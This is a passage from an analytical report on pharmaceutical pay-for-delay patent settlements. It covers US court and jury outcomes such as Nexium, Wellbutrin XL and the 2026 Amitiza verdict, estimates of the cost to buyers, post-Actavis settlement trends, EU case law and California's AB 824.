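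The buyers called this result absurd. By their figures, the no-AG promise was worth $300 million to $690 million to Ranbaxy and would cost AstraZeneca about $500 million in sales. They argued that AstraZeneca would not have given up so much unless it was getting a later entry date in return. The First Circuit answered that proving a violation does not prove an injury. The jury may have thought that AstraZeneca was confident in its patents and would have kept litigating if it could not pay. In that case, the payment removed a risk of competition, which is enough for a violation under Actavis, but nobody had shown that the competition would have come.

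The evidence the jury never heard may matter more than the legal distinction. Two defense witnesses testified that AstraZeneca had never shown it was willing to accept another date. In reply, the buyers wanted to present an FTC staff study and call an economist who would say that nearly all such cases can settle without a reverse payment, and that entry in February 2012 would have suited both companies. The judge excluded both because the buyers should have presented them in their main case. He also excluded an estimate of the entry date based on share prices. The First Circuit questioned whether that method was relevant to predicting settlement terms.

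The FTC used similar evidence to beat Impax. In both cases, defense witnesses said the brand would not have agreed to earlier generic entry, and the other side had to answer with evidence about industry practice and economics. The FTC's commissioners heard that evidence and did not believe the negotiator, but the Nexium jurors heard much less of it.

### Wellbutrin XL: another company's patent

The Wellbutrin XL case never reached a jury. GSK sold the antidepressant under a license from Biovail, which had sued the first filer, Anchen. By February 2007, Biovail had lost that suit and was appealing. But Andrx was also suing both GSK and Anchen over the 150 mg tablets, under its own patent.

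The companies settled most of these disputes on the same day, but Biovail's suit against Anchen continued, which was unusual. Teva, which was to distribute Anchen's generic, agreed not to sell the 150 mg version until May 30, 2008, unless Biovail lost its appeal first. GSK agreed not to sell an authorized generic for 180 days. It also paid Andrx $35 million plus royalties for a license, and Anchen received rights to Andrx's patent through that license.

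In *In Re Wellbutrin XL Antitrust Litigation Indirect Purchaser Class* (2017), Judge Jordan, writing for the Third Circuit, ruled for GSK because the buyers had not proved that the deal actually delayed a generic. Showing a risk of delay was not enough. The buyers had succeeded on the payment itself. Bloomberg BNA's *Principles of Antitrust Causation Are Alive and Well(butrin)* (2018) reports that the court valued GSK's promise not to launch an authorized generic at $233 million, said it could be called unjustified, and held that the rule of reason applied.

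Without the settlement, Andrx's patent would have blocked Anchen unless Anchen defeated it or got its own license from Andrx. According to JD Supra's *Third Circuit Holds No Sham Litigation*, the court put Anchen's chance of winning at 20% and found too little evidence that it could have got a license. The trial court had also found, in *In re Wellbutrin XL Antitrust Litig* (2015), that the buyers had laid no proper foundation for their claim that the companies would have settled without the no-AG promise.

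The American Antitrust Institute (2017), a research and advocacy group, asked the Third Circuit to reconsider. It objected that the judges had allowed for a company that pays a large sum out of dislike of risk, although the Supreme Court had treated a large payment as a sign of a weak patent. (Some of the institute's directors and advisers, or their law firms, represented the buyers, and they took no part in its decision to file.)

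The institute is partly right. A brand has little reason to pay a generic that another company's patent will keep out anyway, so the payment is some evidence that GSK and Biovail thought Anchen might be able to enter the market despite Andrx's patent. But the buyers needed to show that Anchen probably would have entered, and when, and the payment doesn't show either.

The Third Circuit is lenient when it reviews complaints, but Wellbutrin shows that it can require much more of plaintiffs once they have had the chance to gather evidence.

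### The Opana and HIV drug trials

Buyers of Opana ER brought their own suit over the settlement the FTC had condemned, but a Chicago jury sided with Endo in 2022. The next year a San Francisco jury rejected claims that Gilead had paid Teva to delay generic versions of two HIV drugs, Truvada and Atripla. Bloomberg Law's *Takeda Antitrust Verdict Seen as Big Win in Generic-Drug Fight* (2026) reports that buyers lost all three jury trials held between Actavis and the spring of 2026.

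The two Opana results are less contradictory than they look. Costa had said that he was asking whether the evidence allowed the commissioners' conclusion, not whether they could have reached a different one. The jurors weighed the evidence themselves and were free to disagree with the commissioners. To win damages, the buyers would also have had to prove a loss, which the FTC did not have to do.

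### Amitiza: the first win for buyers

On May 18, 2026, a federal jury in Boston found that Takeda had illegally delayed a generic version of its constipation drug Amitiza and set damages at $884,943,990. No private plaintiff had won a reverse-payment trial before.

Takeda had sued the first filer, Par Pharmaceutical, in 2013. They settled in late 2014. Par agreed not to launch its generic until January 1, 2021, and to pay Takeda half its gross profits on the generic. The royalty would fall to 15% if one more generic entered, and to zero if two or more did.

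In the settlement, Takeda expressly reserved the right to sell an authorized generic. But the buyers said the royalty terms amounted to an unspoken promise not to sell one, as in the earlier example of a royalty that falls if the brand competes. In October 2025 Judge Joun let the case go to trial after finding that a jury should decide some questions about this indirect evidence of an agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS, Walgreens Inch Toward Trial in Amitiza Pay-for-Delay Case* (2025).

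The plaintiffs had also alleged in their complaint that the 50% royalty rate was itself a payment, because sellers of authorized generics typically pay 90%, according to A&O Shearman's *First Jury Verdict For Private Plaintiffs In Pay-For-Delay Litigation* (2026). On gross profits of $100 million, Par would keep $50 million instead of $10 million. That comparison works only if Par was like a company selling Takeda's own product under license, since a generic maker that had won its patent case would have owed no royalty.

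Takeda defended the deal as an ordinary settlement. It said any delay came from the FDA, which had not yet approved Par's generic. It also said there would be no generic in 2026 without the settlement, because Takeda's patent protection ran until October 2027.

The jurors found that Takeda had market power, that it had implicitly promised not to sell an authorized generic, and that the royalty terms contained a large and unjustified payment. They also found that, without the illegal agreement, a generic would have launched in April 2018. They had to imagine a different deal both to decide whether the royalty terms contained a payment and to decide when a generic would have arrived.

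Katten reports that the buyers in this trial offered extensive evidence of what would have happened without the payment, including expert testimony on whether the patents were valid. The Nexium buyers had chosen not to make that case. It is hard to know how much the evidence mattered to the jurors, but it at least gave them a reason to doubt that Takeda could have kept generics off the market until 2027.

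April 2018 was a compromise of sorts between the date alleged in the complaint, January 2016 at the latest, and Takeda's position, which implied no delay. Katten notes that the buyers' experts had modeled April 2018 as one of their scenarios.

### How the damages were built

The entry date largely determines the damages. Experts estimate what each group of buyers would have paid if generics had been available from that date, and subtract it from what they did pay. Suppose a wholesaler bought a million pills a year at $5 each, and would have bought 900,000 of them as generics at $1 each if it could. It overpaid by $3.6 million a year. Over the two years and nine months from April 2018 to January 2021, it lost $9.9 million, or $29.7 million after trebling. Actual models are more complicated because prices keep falling as more generics enter. The loss can also continue after the first generic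 arrives, since its late start delays the others.

The whole Amitiza award averages about $27 million a month over the 33 months of delay, before trebling. A jury that found the delay to be a year longer or shorter would therefore change the award by hundreds of millions of dollars.

The award covers three groups.

| Buyers | Jury's award | After trebling |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesalers and others that bought directly from Takeda | about $475 million | about $1.4 billion |
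| Individual retailers, including CVS and Walgreens | about $347 million | about $1.0 billion |
| Insurers and other health plans | about $63 million | no automatic trebling |

Only the first two groups won on federal claims, which carry automatic trebling. Katten puts the possible total at about $2.5 billion.

### After the verdict

Takeda can be made to pay the jury's award only after Joun enters judgment, and the two sides have been arguing about the amount. Law360's *Takeda Says Rebates, Subsidies Cut $885M IBS Drug Verdict* describes a dispute with the health plans over rebates that Takeda paid and Medicare subsidies that lowered the plans' costs. Takeda says a plan that got part of the price back did not lose the full overcharge. On August 11, Joun said the company and a class of buyers would litigate possible adjustments to the damages (Vickers, 2026, *Takeda, Amitiza buyers to litigate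 damages calculation after US antitrust trial*).

Takeda also tried to break up a class of buyers, which could have forced its members to sue separately. The court refused, according to Law360's *Takeda Can't Decertify Amitiza Class After $885M Jury Loss*.

Takeda said after the verdict that the trial had involved evidentiary and legal errors, PYMNTS reported. Takeda's new chief executive, Julie Kim, told shareholders in June that the company planned to appeal. The Japanese business magazine FACTA (2026) expected a judgment in the second half of the year. It reported that Takeda had set aside 402.5 billion yen, roughly the size of the trebled award, which pushed the company into a loss for the year ending in March 2026. Any appeal would go to the First Circuit, which decided Nexium. Takeda seems likely to challenge the implied promise, since the buyers had to infer it from royalty terms in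 a contract that expressly let Takeda compete.

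## How much delay the deals cause and what it costs

The Amitiza jury found that delaying generic versions of that one drug had cost buyers $885 million. Published estimates for the whole American market range from $600 million to $37 billion a year. They differ mostly because they depend on different answers to a question juries also face: when would generics have arrived if nobody had paid their makers to wait?

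### The 17-month gap

Scholars and politicians usually cite the FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), a staff study of the settlements that companies had to report under the 2003 law. Brands and generics filed 218 final settlements between January 2004 and September 2009. In 66 of them, the brand compensated the generic and the generic agreed to hold back its product. The generic was a first filer in 51 of those 66.

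The staff measured the time from the signing of each settlement to the generic's entry date. For each drug, they used only the settlement with the earliest entry date, and they gave more weight to drugs with larger sales. Generic companies that received compensation agreed to enter the market nearly 17 months later, on average, than those that did not. The staff put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at less than 1%.

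This is what the theory predicts, but brands choose when to pay, so the two groups of deals may differ in other ways. The staff checked that the drugs had similar sales but did not adjust for how long each patent had left to run. For example, brands might tend to pay when a patent has ten years left and settle without paying when it has seven. If the odds in court were even, settlements without any payment would let generics enter after about 5 years in the first group and 3.5 years in the second, an 18-month gap due entirely to the time left on the patents.

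The 17-month estimate could also be too low. If brands pay mainly to protect weak patents, the generic companies they pay would otherwise have entered sooner than most.

Outsiders could not check which of these was true, because the FTC did not name the drugs. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010), a law firm's note to clients, called the study "a political document more than a helpful guideline." The FTC was asking Congress for a law against the deals at the time, which is a reason to look closely at the arithmetic that its staff did publish.

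### From 17 months to $3.5 billion

The staff multiplied the sales that payments would affect by the discount buyers were missing and the length of the delay.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly sales of brand drugs still facing a patent challenge | $90 billion |
| Share of those drugs that settle in a year | 15% |
| Share of settlements with both payment and delay | 24% |
| Yearly sales of the drugs affected | $3.2 billion |
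| Buyers' saving once several generics compete | 77% |
| Extra delay | 1.42 years |
| Cost to buyers | $3.5 billion |

The 77% comes from multiplying an 85% discount by the 90% of prescriptions it applies to. The $3.5 billion is the total that buyers eventually overpay because of the deals signed in one year, not the amount they overpay in that year.

The staff acknowledged that the result depends heavily on two of these numbers. If settlements cover only 7% of drugs each year and the delay is six months, the cost falls to $0.6 billion. With 18% and a delay of two and a half years, it rises to $7.5 billion. The staff also assumed that companies would keep settling as they had since 2005, when the Eleventh Circuit's Schering-Plough decision made payments fairly safe. The result is a forecast of what a ban would save and is of little use for estimating costs after Actavis.

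### Why Feldman's estimate is so much higher

Feldman (2022), in *The Price Tag of "Pay-for-Delay"*, argued that the FTC's figure was far too low. From 40 drugs whose makers had reportedly made such deals, Feldman kept the 12 that fit the available data, insurance claims from one million members of Medicare's drug program. For each drug, Feldman estimated how much less buyers would have paid if generics had been on sale during the delay, then scaled the average up to the whole population and to all the deals from 2006 to 2017.

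Feldman used two starting dates for the delay and three ways of setting its length. The six results below are in billions of dollars a year.

| Length of delay | Delay starts when the 30-month stay ends | Delay starts when the main protections expire |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's own | 37.1 | 17.1 |
| Average of the 12 drugs | 28.9 | 15.8 |
| The FTC's 17 months | 9.7 | 6.2 |

The first starting date assumes that without the deal a generic would have launched as soon as the FDA could approve it. For the narcolepsy drug Provigil, the stay ended in September 2005 and the settlements allowed generics in April 2012, so Feldman counted six and a half years of delay. This method assumes that the brand had no chance of winning its patent suit and that generic makers would always have risked launching before a ruling, though many prefer to wait.

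The second starting date, when the patent on the active ingredient and any special FDA protections had both expired, is more reasonable because only secondary patents remained (Feldman had to estimate this date for three drugs). These patents cover things like coatings or formulations, and courts often reject them. Feldman reduced the costs by 27% to allow for brands that would have won, because an FTC study had found that generics won 73% of the cases decided between 1992 and 2002. Of the three win rates that Elhauge and Krueger cite, this is the most favorable to generics. With the least favorable, 48%, the $17.1 billion would be about $11.2 billion.

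On the dates Feldman lists, the delays average about 51 months by the first method and 42 by the second. The FTC's estimate is shorter, at 17 months, because its staff compared deals that included a payment with deals that didn't, while Feldman compared the deals with a market in which the generic enters without any settlement. The staff's comparison is closer to what a ban on payments would change, since many companies would still settle.

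The rest of the gap comes mainly from how Feldman scaled up from the 12 drugs. The FTC had counted 276 settlements with compensation in those years. Feldman assumed two settlements per drug and multiplied the average per drug by 138. According to figures in the FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*, the brand paid only litigation fees of less than $7 million in 113 of the 276 settlements. Without those 113, Feldman's range would be about $3.7 billion to $21.9 billion a year.

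The 12 drugs are also probably not typical. Feldman found them through lawsuits, news reports and lists of notorious deals, which tend to feature drugs with large sales. But Feldman also lowered the estimate by excluding Lipitor, because its cost was so large, and by assuming that generics save buyers about half the brand's price after rebates, less than the FTC's 77%.

Feldman's more cautious method gives $3.7 billion when it uses the FTC's delay and excludes the fee-only settlements, almost the same as the FTC's $3.5 billion. The closeness is partly luck, but it suggests that the two estimates differ mostly in when they assume generics would have entered, and the higher figures depend on an assumption that is hard to defend.

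### What investors expected

Share prices can be used to estimate the stakes without choosing an entry date, because they already reflect investors' guesses about it. In *The Distribution of Surplus in the US Pharmaceutical Industry*, Jacobo-Rubio, Turner and Williams (2020) studied how share prices moved when courts ruled in paragraph IV cases. These price changes understate the stakes because investors partly expect each result. If investors gave a brand a 70% chance of winning and it loses, its shares fall by only 70% of the difference between winning and losing. After adjusting for this and for possible appeals, the economists estimated that an average case was worth $4.3 billion to the brand and $204.3 million to the generic.

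A brand therefore has about 21 times as much to lose as its challenger has to gain, compared with three times in the earlier worked example. Suppose a patent has ten years left and these stakes are spread evenly over them, so a year of delay is worth $430 million to the brand and costs the generic about $20 million. A payment of $50 million above the brand's legal costs then proves only about six weeks of delay, but the generic would accept a delay of almost two and a half years in return for it. The averages come from cases that reached a ruling, and cases that settle may involve different sums.

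Drake and McGuire (2024), in *Using Stock Price Movements to Estimate the Harm from Collusive Drug Patent Litigation Settlements*, applied a similar method to the settlements themselves. They collected 64 settlements from 2014 to 2023 and judged 17 potentially collusive, based on the announcements and information that surfaced later. The brand's share price rose by about 3.5% on average after those 17. It did not move significantly after the others, which matches earlier research.

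If shares rose only because a lawsuit had ended, saving legal fees and removing a risk, they should have risen after ordinary settlements too. Investors apparently thought the suspicious settlements gave the brand more than they had expected, while ordinary ones gave it about what they had expected.

From the price increases, Drake and McGuire calculated that the 17 deals raised American drug spending by $3.1 billion to $3.2 billion a year. Over ten years that is about $1.8 billion per deal, which by the FTC's arithmetic is the cost of a 17-month delay for a drug with yearly sales of $1.7 billion. So the figure is plausible for best-selling drugs. Drake and McGuire also suggest that the cost for the whole industry may be closer to $12 billion a year. That estimate is almost four times their result for the 17 deals, so its accuracy depends on how closely these deals resemble the rest.

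Sorting the settlements using information that surfaced later may have made the 3.5% too high. Such information often comes from antitrust suits, and buyers are more likely to sue over a deal that visibly helped the brand. Some settlements may therefore have counted as suspicious partly because they turned out well for the brand. Seventeen is also a small sample for estimating an average.

The estimate that these deals cost several billion dollars a year before Actavis seems well supported. Explicit payments nearly disappeared afterward, but the share-price evidence suggests that some of the cost remained.

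### What happened to payments after 2013

The FTC's counts of filed settlements run through the end of fiscal year 2021, in September 2021. The agency reported fiscal years 2018 through 2021 together in January 2025 (Nordby 2026, *Trends in Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements Since Actavis and Private Plaintiffs' Causation Requirement*).

| Fiscal year | Final settlements | With compensation and delayed entry | Same, without those paying only litigation fees under $7 million |
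|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2006 | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| 2008 | 66 | 16 | 15 |
| 2010 | 113 | 31 | 17 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2014 | 160 | 21 | 11 |
| 2016 | 232 | 30 | 1 |
| 2018 | 245 | 38 | 2 |
| 2020 | 205 | 20 | 1 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

The share of settlements that included compensation beyond modest legal fees fell from 21% in 2005–2012 to less than 2% in 2014–2021. The FTC reported that the number of promises not to market an authorized generic fell from 19 in 2012 to one in 2016.

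Companies seem to have adjusted their settlements as the law became stricter or more lenient. The FTC knew of no pay-for-delay settlements between April 1999 and the end of 2004, while it was bringing cases against them. They returned in 2005, and by 2006 half of all settlements included compensation. The later fall may have begun slightly before Actavis. The count in the last column dropped from 33 to 15 in fiscal 2013, although the Supreme Court did not rule until June of that year. The Third Circuit's K-Dur decision had already given companies a reason to be cautious.

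The payments that remain seem designed to stay within the rules. In all 33 of the 2021 settlements with compensation, the brand paid only litigation fees. These averaged about $3.1 million and ranged from $100,000 to $7 million, which is the limit the FTC set for AbbVie. Even payments this small may buy some delay. With the average stakes above, a generic company would wait about four more months in exchange for $7 million, and those months would be worth almost $150 million to the brand.

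### Deterrence or disguise

The counts cover only what is visible in the filed agreements. Since fiscal 2013 the FTC has also tracked what it calls possible compensation, meaning terms that may be worth something to the generic company, depending on the market. One example is a royalty that falls if the brand company launches an authorized generic. Another is a much earlier entry date abroad, as in the Humira settlements.

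The most common kind in 2021 was a limit on how much the generic company may sell, which appeared in 11 agreements. The FTC found such limits in 23 agreements on eight drugs between fiscal 2018 and 2021. A generic company that can supply only a small part of the market has little reason to cut its price, because it could not serve the extra customers. It can sell its quota for slightly less than the brand charges, and the two companies share the monopoly profit. If the limit is loose, the generic may compete almost normally. Measuring delay by entry dates can miss the effect of these deals, since the generic is officially on the market while prices stay high.

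Karas, Anderson and Feldman, in *Pharmaceutical 'Pay-for-Delay' Reexamined*, argue that companies responded to Actavis by making payments smaller and more discreet. Feldman adds that the FTC is optimistic largely because it cannot classify most settlements. Feldman also points out that 80% of the settlements filed in 2017 had an acceleration clause and 90% gave the generic company rights to patents outside the lawsuit.

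Rights to other patents are too common in settlements to identify the harmful deals, since 187 of 199 settlements in 2021 included them. Generic companies have an ordinary reason to want these rights, because without them the brand could sue again over a different patent. Acceleration clauses are more troubling. *Most-Favored Entry Clauses in Drug Patent Litigation Settlements as a Potential Reverse Payment* (Drake and McGuire, 2022) found that such a clause can work as a reverse payment and may delay other challengers as well as the company that settles. It also found that the usual test, whether the payment exceeds saved legal costs, can wrongly clear such a deal.

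Still, deterrence probably explains most of the fall. In 2021, 17 settlements, about 9% of the total, contained possible compensation. Even if all 17 concealed a payment, that proportion would be well below the 24% that openly included more than modest legal fees in 2012. Drake and McGuire also found no significant rise in brands' share prices after settlements that appeared to contain no payment. If hidden payments were common in those settlements, share prices should have risen, because investors would notice an unexpectedly late entry date even if they couldn't see the hidden term.

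Which drugs the deals cover matters more to buyers than how many deals there are. The FTC treats a falling royalty, like the one in the Amitiza settlement, as possible rather than definite compensation. A few deals with such royalties on best-selling drugs could cost buyers as much as the many cruder deals made before 2013.

The FTC already has some of the data that could show whether companies stopped the payments or hid them. Generics should now be getting earlier entry dates, relative to the life left in similar patents, if the payments stopped, and dates about as late as before if they were hidden. The filings contain the dates, but the annual reports give only counts of terms. It would also help to know how often brands launch authorized generics during the first filer's 180 days. If brands have stopped promising not to launch them but still rarely do, they are probably still making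 some of those promises without stating them.

Side deals have been easier to check since October 2018, when companies became required to file any other agreement they make within 30 days of a reportable one. In 2021, 22 settlements came with such agreements. Three of those included litigation fees, and one of the three also contained possible compensation. A company could presumably still hide a payment by waiting more than 30 days to agree to it.

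### Did patent challenges or settlements decline?

Drug companies and their trade associations had shared Chief Justice Roberts's fear that antitrust scrutiny would lead to fewer settlements and fewer patent challenges.

The evidence goes against the prediction about settlements. Companies filed 140 settlements in fiscal 2012 and 232 in 2016, and the number has stayed near 200 or above since. Payments may once have made settling easier. The FTC study reported that the share of challenged drugs that settled each year rose from 7% to 18% between 2004 and 2008, mostly after the Schering-Plough decision. But settlements kept rising after the payments had almost vanished, so most companies evidently didn't need payments to settle.

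Part of the increase reflects more generic makers settling over each drug. The number of separate drugs rose from 88 in 2012 to 103 in 2016, but had fallen to 86 by 2021. The count of drugs gives no evidence of a collapse, but it is less impressive than the total.

It is harder to know whether challenges declined. Most settlements in 2016 ended suits that began before companies could have adjusted to Actavis, and nobody can count the challenges that generic makers decided not to bring. Feldman cites a 2015 article by Krickl and Avery, *Roberts Was Wrong*, which concluded that the extra scrutiny had sped up generic competition, but two years after Actavis was early to judge.

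A ban on these payments might discourage somewhat more patent challenges than the FTC staff expected in 2010. They thought the loss would be very small because only 24% of settlements involved both a payment and delay, so a generic maker could not count on being paid. But if a challenge is worth 100 without a payment and 200 with one, a 24% chance of being paid makes it worth 124, and a ban removes almost a fifth of that. A generic maker with a doubtful case over a small drug might well decide not to bring a challenge.

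If pay-for-delay deals were banned, generic companies would still have ample incentive to challenge the patent on a typical drug. A challenger with an even chance of winning $204 million can expect about $100 million before costs, and Roberts quoted estimates of up to $10 million for the cost of a whole patent suit. A ban would mainly discourage companies from bringing challenges just to get the payment, and those challenges seldom help buyers.

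A stricter California law that took effect at the start of 2020 provided another test. The FTC's *MMA reports no tricks or treats just facts* (2020) compared the first nine months of that year with the same period in 2019. Settlements without a payment that licensed the generic to enter before the patent expired appeared to have increased slightly.

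## Stricter rules in Europe and California

California's law makes reverse payments easier to condemn than the rule of reason does. European courts have had a similar effect without a new statute, by interpreting the general ban on anticompetitive agreements in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

Article 101 covers agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. To rely on effects, a regulator must show what the agreement did, or could do, to the market. If an agreement is harmful enough by nature, it is a restriction by object, and the regulator can skip that step. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, investigates and imposes fines itself. Companies can appeal to the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

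### Paroxetine and the European test

The CJEU set out its test in *Generics (UK) Ltd and Others v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), a British case about GSK's antidepressant paroxetine. GSK's patent on the active ingredient had expired in 1999, but it held newer patents, including one on four crystal forms of the ingredient and the process for making them. In 2002 it settled with two challengers, Generics (UK) and Alpharma. GSK bought Generics (UK)'s paroxetine stock for $12.5 million and promised the company a marketing allowance of £1.65 million a year. It agreed to pay Alpharma £3 million for the cost of preparing its launch and £100,000 a month for a year. GSK also contributed to both companies' legal costs. In return, each dropped its patent challenge and agreed to sell only paroxetine made by GSK, in limited quantities.

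The UK's competition authority fined the companies about £45 million in 2016. They appealed, and the tribunal asked the CJEU how EU law treats such deals.

Under the CJEU's answer, a court first decides whether the generic company was a potential competitor, with "real and concrete possibilities" of entering the market. The company must have firmly intended to enter and been able to do so. Applying for approval, building up stock and challenging the patent are evidence of this. It must also have faced no insurmountable barrier. A patent on a manufacturing process is not enough by itself to be such a barrier, even if a judge has temporarily ordered the generic off the market. The court should not estimate who would have won the patent case.

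The court then adds up everything of value that the brand gave the generic, including expected profits from a distribution contract. It subtracts saved legal costs, a fair price for real goods or services, and money for releasing the brand from a promise to cover the generic's losses from a temporary injunction. If the remainder has no plausible explanation except the companies' shared interest in not competing, and is large enough to persuade the generic to stay out of the market, the agreement is a restriction by object.

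A generic may settle for less than it would have earned by winning. In the ten-year example without legal costs, winning was worth 200 to the generic but going to court was worth only 100, so it could accept a payment of 120.

In this test, the payment helps to show why the generic stayed out. The CJEU also treats it as a sign that the generic could have entered, since the brand evidently saw a threat. Using the payment for both purposes would be circular without other evidence, which is why the generic's preparatory steps matter.

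GSK's side argued that the deals stayed within the scope of the patent. The CJEU rejected that argument in much the same way as Breyer had. It said that a patent lets its owner oppose infringement, but does not let the owner make contracts that break competition law.

The CJEU said a deal could avoid the label if its proven benefits to competition raised a reasonable doubt about its harm. GSK's deals had slightly lowered the price of paroxetine, but the CJEU thought such benefits were minimal and probably uncertain, because the generic companies could sell only a fixed quantity.

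If a regulator has to argue from effects instead, it must establish what could realistically have happened without the deal. It doesn't need to show that the generic would probably have won, or that the companies would probably have agreed to an earlier entry date. A 40% chance that the generic would have won could therefore support a finding that the deal infringed European competition law, while an American buyer who can show only that chance may recover nothing.

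### Lundbeck and later patent victories

Lundbeck, a Danish company, sold the antidepressant citalopram. Its original patents lasted until 2003 in some countries, and it had obtained new patents on other ways of making the drug. In 2002 it paid four generic makers to stay off the market. It did this with cash, by buying their stocks of the drug to destroy them, and by guaranteeing profits on a distribution contract. The European Commission imposed fines totaling €145.9 million in 2013, according to Steptoe's *The Long-Awaited Court of Justice of the EU Judgments*. The Commission had found that three of the companies received about as much as they expected to earn by entering the market, and that the fourth, Ranbaxy, received considerably more.

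The CJEU dismissed every appeal in March 2021. Lundbeck had pointed out that patent authorities upheld one of its new patents in 2009, and that it had won temporary court orders in more than half the cases it started in 2002 and 2003. Covington's *The CJEU's Lundbeck Judgment* (2021) explains that the CJEU would not use these later results to decide whether the companies had been potential competitors when they signed. Later evidence counts only if it clarifies the situation at that time. Costa applied a similar rule against Impax the same year.

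The CJEU rejected two other defenses. One was that the generic makers did not yet have approval to sell citalopram, but they had taken steps to get it. The other was that Lundbeck's contracts, unlike GSK's, did not forbid patent challenges. The court reasoned that companies paid this much had no incentive to bring one.

The CJEU also held that the Commission can prove a restriction by object without showing what would have happened if there had been no agreement. The Nexium buyers lost their case in the United States on that question.

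### Servier and payment in territory

The Commission had more difficulty with Servier's settlements over its heart drug perindopril. In 2014 it fined Servier and several generic makers a total of €427.7 million. Most of the generic makers had taken payments to stay out of the market, but Servier paid nothing in its main deal with Krka, a Slovenian company.

The CJEU's *European Commission v KRKA* (2024) describes a settlement between Servier and Krka over the drug perindopril. Krka was already selling perindopril in several central and eastern European countries, including Hungary and Poland, and was preparing to enter France, the Netherlands and the UK. In July 2006 the European Patent Office upheld Servier's patent on the crystal form that Krka used. On October 3 a British judge temporarily barred Krka from selling its version in the UK. The companies settled on October 27. Krka dropped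 its challenges and agreed not to sell an infringing version anywhere the patent was in force without Servier's permission. Servier licensed Krka to sell in seven countries, including Hungary and Poland, for a 3% royalty. In January 2007 Servier paid Krka €30 million for two patent applications.

The accused copier paid the royalty to the patent owner, as in an ordinary settlement. In 2018 the General Court annulled the Commission's findings about Krka. It also annulled a separate finding that Servier had abused a dominant position, because it thought the Commission had defined the market too narrowly. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The One That Almost Got Away* (2024), this was the only pay-for-delay case from that period in which the companies won even a partial victory in the General Court.

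The CJEU reversed most of this in June 2024. It judged the license and the settlement together, because the license would not have been possible without the settlement. Together they divided the markets between the two companies. Krka sold alongside Servier in seven countries, and the license for those countries was its payment for leaving the others to Servier.

American buyers made a similar argument about Humira and lost. Both cases share the difficulty that a patent holder may grant better terms in countries where its patent position is weaker. In September 2006 a Hungarian court refused to block Krka's sales, and Poland did not grant the equivalent patent until 2010, so Krka may have got a cheap license in those countries partly because Servier had less to enforce.

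The 2024 judgments also made the test stricter. According to A&O Shearman's *ECJ's Servier judgments clarify the analytical framework in "pay-for-delay" cases*, benefits to competition no longer matter in deciding whether an agreement is a restriction by object. Companies can still seek an exemption under another part of Article 101, but they then bear the burden of proof. This matters most for deals like Krka's, where a license can help buyers in some countries while the settlement hurts buyers elsewhere. Krka was already selling in some of the licensed countries, so buyers there probably gained less than it appears.

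The Commission still did not win on every point. The CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice rules on the existence of agreements* (2024) reports that the court sent the dispute over the €30 million patent purchase back to the General Court. The court also cut Servier's fine for a deal with another generic maker, Lupin, from €37.1 million to €34.7 million, because the General Court had got the length of the infringement wrong. It rejected the General Court's reason for annulling the dominance finding, which accounted for €41.3 million of Servier's fines according to Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*. Crofts' *Krka drops appeal in EU court fight over 'pay for delay' abuse* (2025) reports that Krka withdrew its own case in October 2025, a few weeks before the hearing.

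### Teva, Cephalon and the side deals

In June 2005, Teva began selling a generic version of Cephalon's sleep-disorder drug Provigil (modafinil) in the UK. Cephalon sued the next month. According to the EU General Court, Teva agreed to stop selling before a judge could hear the request for an injunction, and Cephalon provided a £2.1 million bond to cover damages Teva could claim if it won. They settled later that year, and Teva agreed to stay off the market.

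Cephalon transferred much of the value to Teva through business contracts. Sidley's *EU General Court Issues Judgment in Teva Cephalon Patent Settlement Case* (2023) lists, among other terms, a license to data from Parkinson's disease research unrelated to modafinil and a five-year exclusive right to distribute Cephalon's modafinil products in the UK. Cephalon also paid toward Teva's litigation costs. In 2020 the Commission fined Teva €30 million and fined Cephalon, which Teva had bought in 2011, €30.5 million.

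The CJEU upheld the decision on October 23, 2025. According to Slaughter and May, it agreed that only the companies' interest in not competing explained the various transfers. The court also confirmed that the test from the paroxetine case applies when the payment is made through ordinary-looking contracts.

In Bystolic, the Second Circuit dismissed a complaint about similar side deals because it found that each contract had a plausible business reason. The two cases are not fully comparable, since the American buyers had not yet had discovery, while the Commission had finished its investigation. Still, a company may find it fairly easy to show that a contract could make business sense, and much harder to explain why it signed the contract while settling a patent suit with the other party to it.

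### California's presumption

California's Assembly Bill 824 (AB 824), passed in 2019, presumes that a drug patent settlement is anticompetitive if the generic company receives anything of value and agrees to hold back its product for any length of time. The law expressly counts no-AG promises and exclusive licenses as things of value. It does not count an entry date before the patent expires, a promise not to sue, or limited compensation for saved legal costs, never more than $7.5 million.

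The companies can rebut the presumption by showing either that the payment was fair compensation solely for other goods or services, or that the agreement directly produced benefits to competition that outweigh its harm. They have to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, but the court may not assume that the patent was valid and infringed, or that a deal is good for competition because it allows entry before the patent expires.

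A company that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $20 million or three times the value the generic company received, whichever is greater. For a payment of $2 million, the maximum is $20 million, or ten times the payment. Individuals who assist are also liable, according to White & Case's *Dreamin' of entering a patent settlement agreement in California*.

The Association for Accessible Medicines, the generic makers' trade group, sued to block the law in 2019. An appeals court ordered that suit dismissed in 2020 because the group lacked standing, according to Courthouse News. The group sued again a month later. Its main argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade beyond their borders.

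Judge Nunley accepted that argument in February 2025. MLex's *California pay-for-delay law improperly extends beyond state, US judge rules* (2025) reports that he found AB 824 could apply even where the companies, the agreement and the drug sales had no connection with California. He permanently barred the state from enforcing the law outside its borders, but denied the trade group judgment on its other claims, including that the fines were excessive and that federal law overrode the statute. California can therefore still apply AB 824 to settlements made within the state, but drug companies could avoid it by settling elsewhere.

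Both sides appealed. California argues that the dormant Commerce Clause contains no separate ban on regulating conduct in other states, according to MLex's *California AG asks US appeals court to reverse judgment* (2025). The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of such a ban in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork, but those rules applied to meat sold in California. The trade group wants the court to strike down AB 824 entirely. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on May 19, 2026, according to Law360's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Bonta*, and does not appear to have ruled yet.

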